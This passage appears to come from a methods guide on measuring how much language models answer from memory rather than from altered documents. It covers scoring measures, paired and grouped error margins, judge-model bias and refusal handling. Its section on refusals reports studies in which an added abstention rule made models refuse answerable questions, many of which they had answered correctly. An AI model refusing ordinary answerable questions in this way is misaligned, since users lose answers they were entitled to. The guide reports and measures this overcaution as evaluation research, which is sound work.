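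Even an unpublished test can become less reliable over time if it uses real news, because newer models may have trained on that news. Every model that Dehkordi and colleagues tested came out after the period their news data covers, and the companies behind the commercial models don't disclose their training data. The researchers therefore planned another test using only news published after the models' release.

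As models improve, they are also likely to recognize the subjects of more altered texts, so testers should repeat the naming check for each new model. They should also keep some documents private from the start, because the comparison in the table requires them.

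## Scoring the answers and reporting the result

Suppose a tester has checked the altered texts for leaks and damage, then asks models A and B the same 100 questions in three versions. The scores with original and invented names come from the first section. The replies to the substituted version are new, and in them A uses its memory less often than in the earlier example where it scored 56%.

| Replies out of 100 | Model A | Model B |
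|---|---|---|
| Original text: correct | 92 | 92 |
| Invented names: correct | 80 | 90 |
| Substituted answers: substitute answer | 70 | 88 |
| Substituted answers: original answer | 18 | 2 |
| Substituted answers: anything else, including refusals | 12 | 10 |

### Four measures from the same replies

| Measure | Model A | Model B | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge advantage gap | 92 − 80 = 12 points | 92 − 90 = 2 points | How much memory adds when it agrees with the document |
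| Memorisation ratio | 18/88 = 0.20 | 2/90 = 0.02 | How often memory wins when the reply is one of the two expected answers |
| Shortcut rate | 18/30 = 60% | 2/12 = 17% | How many of the mistakes on substituted text repeat the original answer |
| Ratio of error rates | 20/8 = 2.5 | 10/8 = 1.25 | How many times more mistakes the model makes with invented names |

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A model that reads perfectly scores 100% with both real and invented names, so its gap is zero. But it might still answer from memory whenever a document contradicts what it knows, which only the substituted version would reveal.

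The memorisation ratio ignores refusals, so a model that refused 91 questions, gave the substitute answer to 7 and the original answer to 2 would have a ratio of 0.22, about the same as A's. The shortcut rate describes the mistakes without showing how many there are. If B had given the substitute answer to ten more questions, its only mistakes would be the two original answers, and its shortcut rate would jump from 17% to 100%. (These rates pool all the wrong answers, while *MemoReason* averages by question, so the two kinds of rate aren't comparable.)

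The ratio of error rates is closest to what a user would notice, but it is unstable when a model makes few mistakes. Two more correct answers on the original text would raise A's ratio from 2.5 to 3.3.

None of the four replaces the closed-book test, which shows that A remembers 60 of the 100 answers and B only 20. A used its memory in 18 of its 60 possible conflicts (30%), and B in 2 of its 20 (10%). A is therefore three times as likely as B to answer from memory when there is a conflict, although the memorisation ratio suggests nine times.

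A small gap can also be a sign of weakness. If a model remembers almost nothing, its score will drop little when the names change. Failures unrelated to the names shrink the gap too. If the scoring program couldn't read half of A's replies in each version, A would score 46% and 40%. Its gap would fall from 12 points to 6 and its ratio of error rates from 2.5 to 1.1, even though it would be less useful. For this reason, *MemoReason* ranks models by their score with invented names and lists the other measures beside it. Llama-3.1-8B had one of the smallest gaps but ranked seventh out of nine.

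### The margin of error

To find out how precise a gap is, the tester has to compare the two versions question by question:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in both versions | 77 | 86 |
| Correct only with the original names (lost) | 15 | 6 |
| Correct only with invented names (gained) | 3 | 4 |
| Wrong in both | 5 | 4 |

With *n* questions, the standard error of the gap is

√(lost + gained − (lost − gained)²/*n*) / *n*

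For A, the standard error is √(18 − 1.44)/100, or 4.1 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 8 points, so A's gap is 12 ± 8 points. The same calculation for B gives 2 ± 6 points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing whenever two sets of scores come from the same questions. Hard questions tend to be hard in both sets, and pairing cancels out that shared difficulty. Treating the two versions as separate tests would give wider margins, 9.5 points for A and 8 for B.

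A's interval excludes zero and B's doesn't, but that doesn't show A's gap is larger than B's. The gaps differ by 10 points, and if the two models' gains and losses are unrelated, the margin on that difference is √(8² + 6²), which is also 10 points. Subtracting B's change from A's on each question would give a more accurate margin, and a narrower one if both models tend to lose the same questions.

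Even these margins are slightly too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulated tests with known true scores. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval for a single score contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The usual formula is less accurate with fewer questions. It gives −4% to 38% for B's shortcut rate of 2 out of 12, though a rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends for a simple proportion, is 5% to 45% for B's rate and 42% to 75% for A's 18 out of 30.

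### Questions about the same document

The calculation above also assumes that the questions are independent, but wrong answers tend to cluster within a document. If the software has given one person two different names, a model may get every question about that person wrong.

Suppose the 100 questions come from ten documents with ten questions each, and the changes within a document have a correlation of 0.2. The margin then grows by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 1.7. A's gap becomes 12 ± 13, a range that now includes zero. With 50 documents and two questions on each, the margin would be 9 points, so a tester with a fixed budget should add documents before adding more questions per document.

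Allowing for questions that share a passage can greatly increase the standard error in real tests. Miller found that it made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but only 1.1 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. The tester can't know the factor in advance and has to estimate it from the replies.

A common way to do this is the bootstrap, which *MemoReason* uses:

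1. Draw documents at random until there are as many as in the original set, allowing repeats. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each document drawn, include all its questions in both versions.
3. Calculate the gap for this new set.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

If the tester drew single questions instead, the new sets would break up the groups that fail together, and the range would be too narrow. The method still needs a good number of documents. In small simulated tests, Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model with the grouping built in gave reliable intervals. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does the calculations for paired and grouped comparisons.

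### Scoring several fillings

When a tester fills each value slot three times, the replies can be combined in two ways. The average treats every reply equally. A stricter score counts a question only if the model gets it right with every filling. Suppose a model scores 80% on each of the three fillings, so that its average is also 80%. The strict score depends on where the mistakes fall:

| Mistakes | Correct with all three fillings |
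|---|---|
| On the same questions every time | 80% |
| Independent of each other | 0.8³ = 51% |
| Never twice on the same question | 40% |

The average better predicts how the model will do on one new document. The strict score is more useful to someone who needs the model to handle a question reliably whatever value the document contains. It also distinguishes a model that always fails on a fifth of the questions from one that might fail on any of them. But the strict score falls as the number of fillings rises. With ten fillings and independent mistakes, the same model would get 11%, so a strict score is hard to interpret without knowing the number of fillings.

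A strict score counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly with every set of invented names. Comparing that score with a single run on the original text can produce a gap that has nothing to do with memory. Suppose a model gets 92% on the original text and 92% with each of three sets of invented names, and its mistakes are independent. Its strict score is 0.92³, or about 78%, which is 14 points below its score on the original text.

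Extra fillings improve precision less than extra questions do. If a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, and the fillings act like repeated attempts at the same question, Miller's formula implies that using three fillings per question instead of one reduces the standard error by 25%, while tripling the number of questions reduces it by 42%. Treating 300 replies to 100 questions as 300 independent results therefore exaggerates the precision. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by resampling all paraphrases of a question together, and the same method works for fillings.

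Lowering the temperature to get steadier replies is risky because it can change the score. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and one. The model averages 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at temperature zero, where it always gives its most likely answer.

### Deciding whether an answer is correct

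The simplest scoring program checks whether the reply contains the expected words. If the substitute answer is "Lisbon", it wrongly rejects "the Portuguese capital" and wrongly accepts "definitely not Lisbon". For example, PRGB's scoring penalized models that shortened a full date.

Strict matching can also distort the gap, because real things have more names than invented ones. Suppose the program rejects 5% of A's correct answers with real names but only 1% with invented names. A's scores become 87.4% and 79.2%, and its gap shrinks from 12 points to about 8.

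Many testers use a language model to judge whether a reply means the same as the expected answer. *MemoReason* accepts exact matches and sends only the remaining replies to a judge, so the judge has fewer chances to make a mistake.

A judge model's own memory can interfere with its grading, though. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *What Is Seen Cannot Be Unseen*, had GPT-4o grade replies based on texts that contradicted common knowledge. One text claimed that people can treat a toothache at home and recommended motor oil, so the expected answer to whether home treatment is possible was "yes". The tested model repeated the text's advice, and GPT-4o marked the reply as incorrect, partly because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with people less than people agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Sun and colleagues switched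 to multiple-choice questions as a result.

This kind of mistake is especially harmful in a substitution test. If the judge rejects "Lisbon" because it remembers that Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw, a model that followed the document is scored as if it had ignored it. One precaution is to ask the judge only whether "the Portuguese capital" and "Lisbon" mean the same thing, without mentioning Curie.

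### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

If a tester knows how often the judge is wrong, a formula can correct the score:

*p* = (*q* + *r*₋ − 1) / (*r*₊ + *r*₋ − 1)

Here *q* is the share of replies that the judge accepts, *r*₊ is the share of correct replies that it accepts, *r*₋ is the share of wrong replies that it rejects, and *p* is the corrected score. The tester estimates *r*₊ and *r*₋ by comparing the judge's grades with human grades on a sample of the replies.

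Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct replies and rejects 70% of wrong ones. With invented names, model A gives 80 correct replies and 20 wrong ones. This judge would accept 72 of the correct replies and 6 of the wrong ones, so *q* is 0.78. The correction gives

(0.78 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80

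On the original text, the same judge would turn A's 92% into 85.2%, so the uncorrected gap would be 7.2 points instead of 12. A judge with constant error rates always shrinks the gap, multiplying it by *r*₊ + *r*₋ − 1.

The correction makes the result less precise. With 100 questions, and 200 graded examples split evenly between correct and wrong replies, the method's variance formula gives A's corrected score a margin of error of about 16 points. If people graded A's 100 replies instead, the margin would be 8 points, and they would read half as many replies. For a test this small, human grading makes more sense than using the judge.

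The correction also fails if the judge's error rates differ between the original and substituted text. Suppose the judge accepts only 80% of correct replies on substituted text, because some of them contradict what it remembers. B gives the substitute answer in 88 of its 100 replies, and the judge would accept 74 of the 100. A tester who corrected this figure with the error rates from the original text would get 73% instead of 88%, and could mistake the 15-point error caused by the judge's memory for B's reliance on its own.

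In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a real case of this problem when comparing two models on biology questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, *r*₊ + *r*₋ − 1 was 0.38 for one model's answers but only 0.09 for the other's. Correcting both models' scores with the same rates made the better model look clearly worse. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before relying on shared ones. A placeholder test also needs separate rates for each version of the text.

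Perfect agreement on a sample doesn't rule out mistakes either. *MemoReason* reports that its judge agreed with a person on all 200 examples checked, and concludes with 95% confidence that *r*₊ and *r*₋ are each at least 98.2%. But one rate can be estimated only from correct replies and the other only from wrong ones, so if the sample was half correct and half wrong, the lower bound for each rate is 96.4%.

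### Refusals

Questions whose answers aren't in the document need their own score, because refusing is the right reply to them. When the document does contain the answer, the tester has to decide whether refusing is as bad as being wrong. *PrismRAG* (Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the share of wrong answers from the share of correct ones and counts refusals as zero. Under this rule, answering raises a model's expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. This rule suits a medical assistant better than a reading test, where refusing to answer from a clear document is a failure.

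The wording of the prompt can change the number of refusals considerably. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested the effect of a single added rule on three small models. Every prompt told the models to answer from the context and let them mark a reply as an abstention. One version also told them to abstain if the context lacked enough information. The table shows how often they answered:

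| Passages | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting the true answer | 91.7% | 79.3% |
| One with a substituted answer, four irrelevant | 58.2% | 41.6% |

Nearly half of the answers the rule removed on good passages had been correct. Setiawan also counts every answer to a substituted passage as a failure, because the aim is to see whether models detect bad evidence. A test of contextual faithfulness would count the substitute answer as a success, so the same replies could score poorly in one paper and well in another.

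Refusals affect the memorisation ratio too. Suppose a stricter prompt makes model A refuse 9 of the 18 questions it had answered from memory, and changes nothing else. A still gives 70 substitute answers, but its memorisation ratio drops from 0.20 to 0.11 and its shortcut rate from 60% to 30%. Someone comparing the two results might think A had become better at following documents, when it only refuses more often.

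A model can learn to refuse only when the prompt contains a particular instruction. In an experiment from *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of a model's training prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers left that instruction out of the test prompts, the model's accuracy on such questions fell to zero. A tester should therefore word the instruction the same way for every version, then repeat the test with at least one other wording. The instruction should also require a fixed phrase for refusals, such as *MemoReason*'s "Cannot be determined", so that a program can count them without a judge.

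### What to include in a report

- The version of the test and the number of documents, questions and fillings. (PRGB's English scores for two models rose by at least ten points between versions.)
- Each model's closed-book score, and its score on every version of the text.
- For substituted text, the number of substitute answers, original answers, other wrong answers and refusals.
- The knowledge advantage gap with a paired interval that keeps questions from one document together.
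- For several fillings, both the average and the share of questions correct every time.
- The full prompts, the temperature, and the results with a second wording.
- The matching rules, and any judge's error rates for each model and version.
- The individual replies, so that other people can grade them again.
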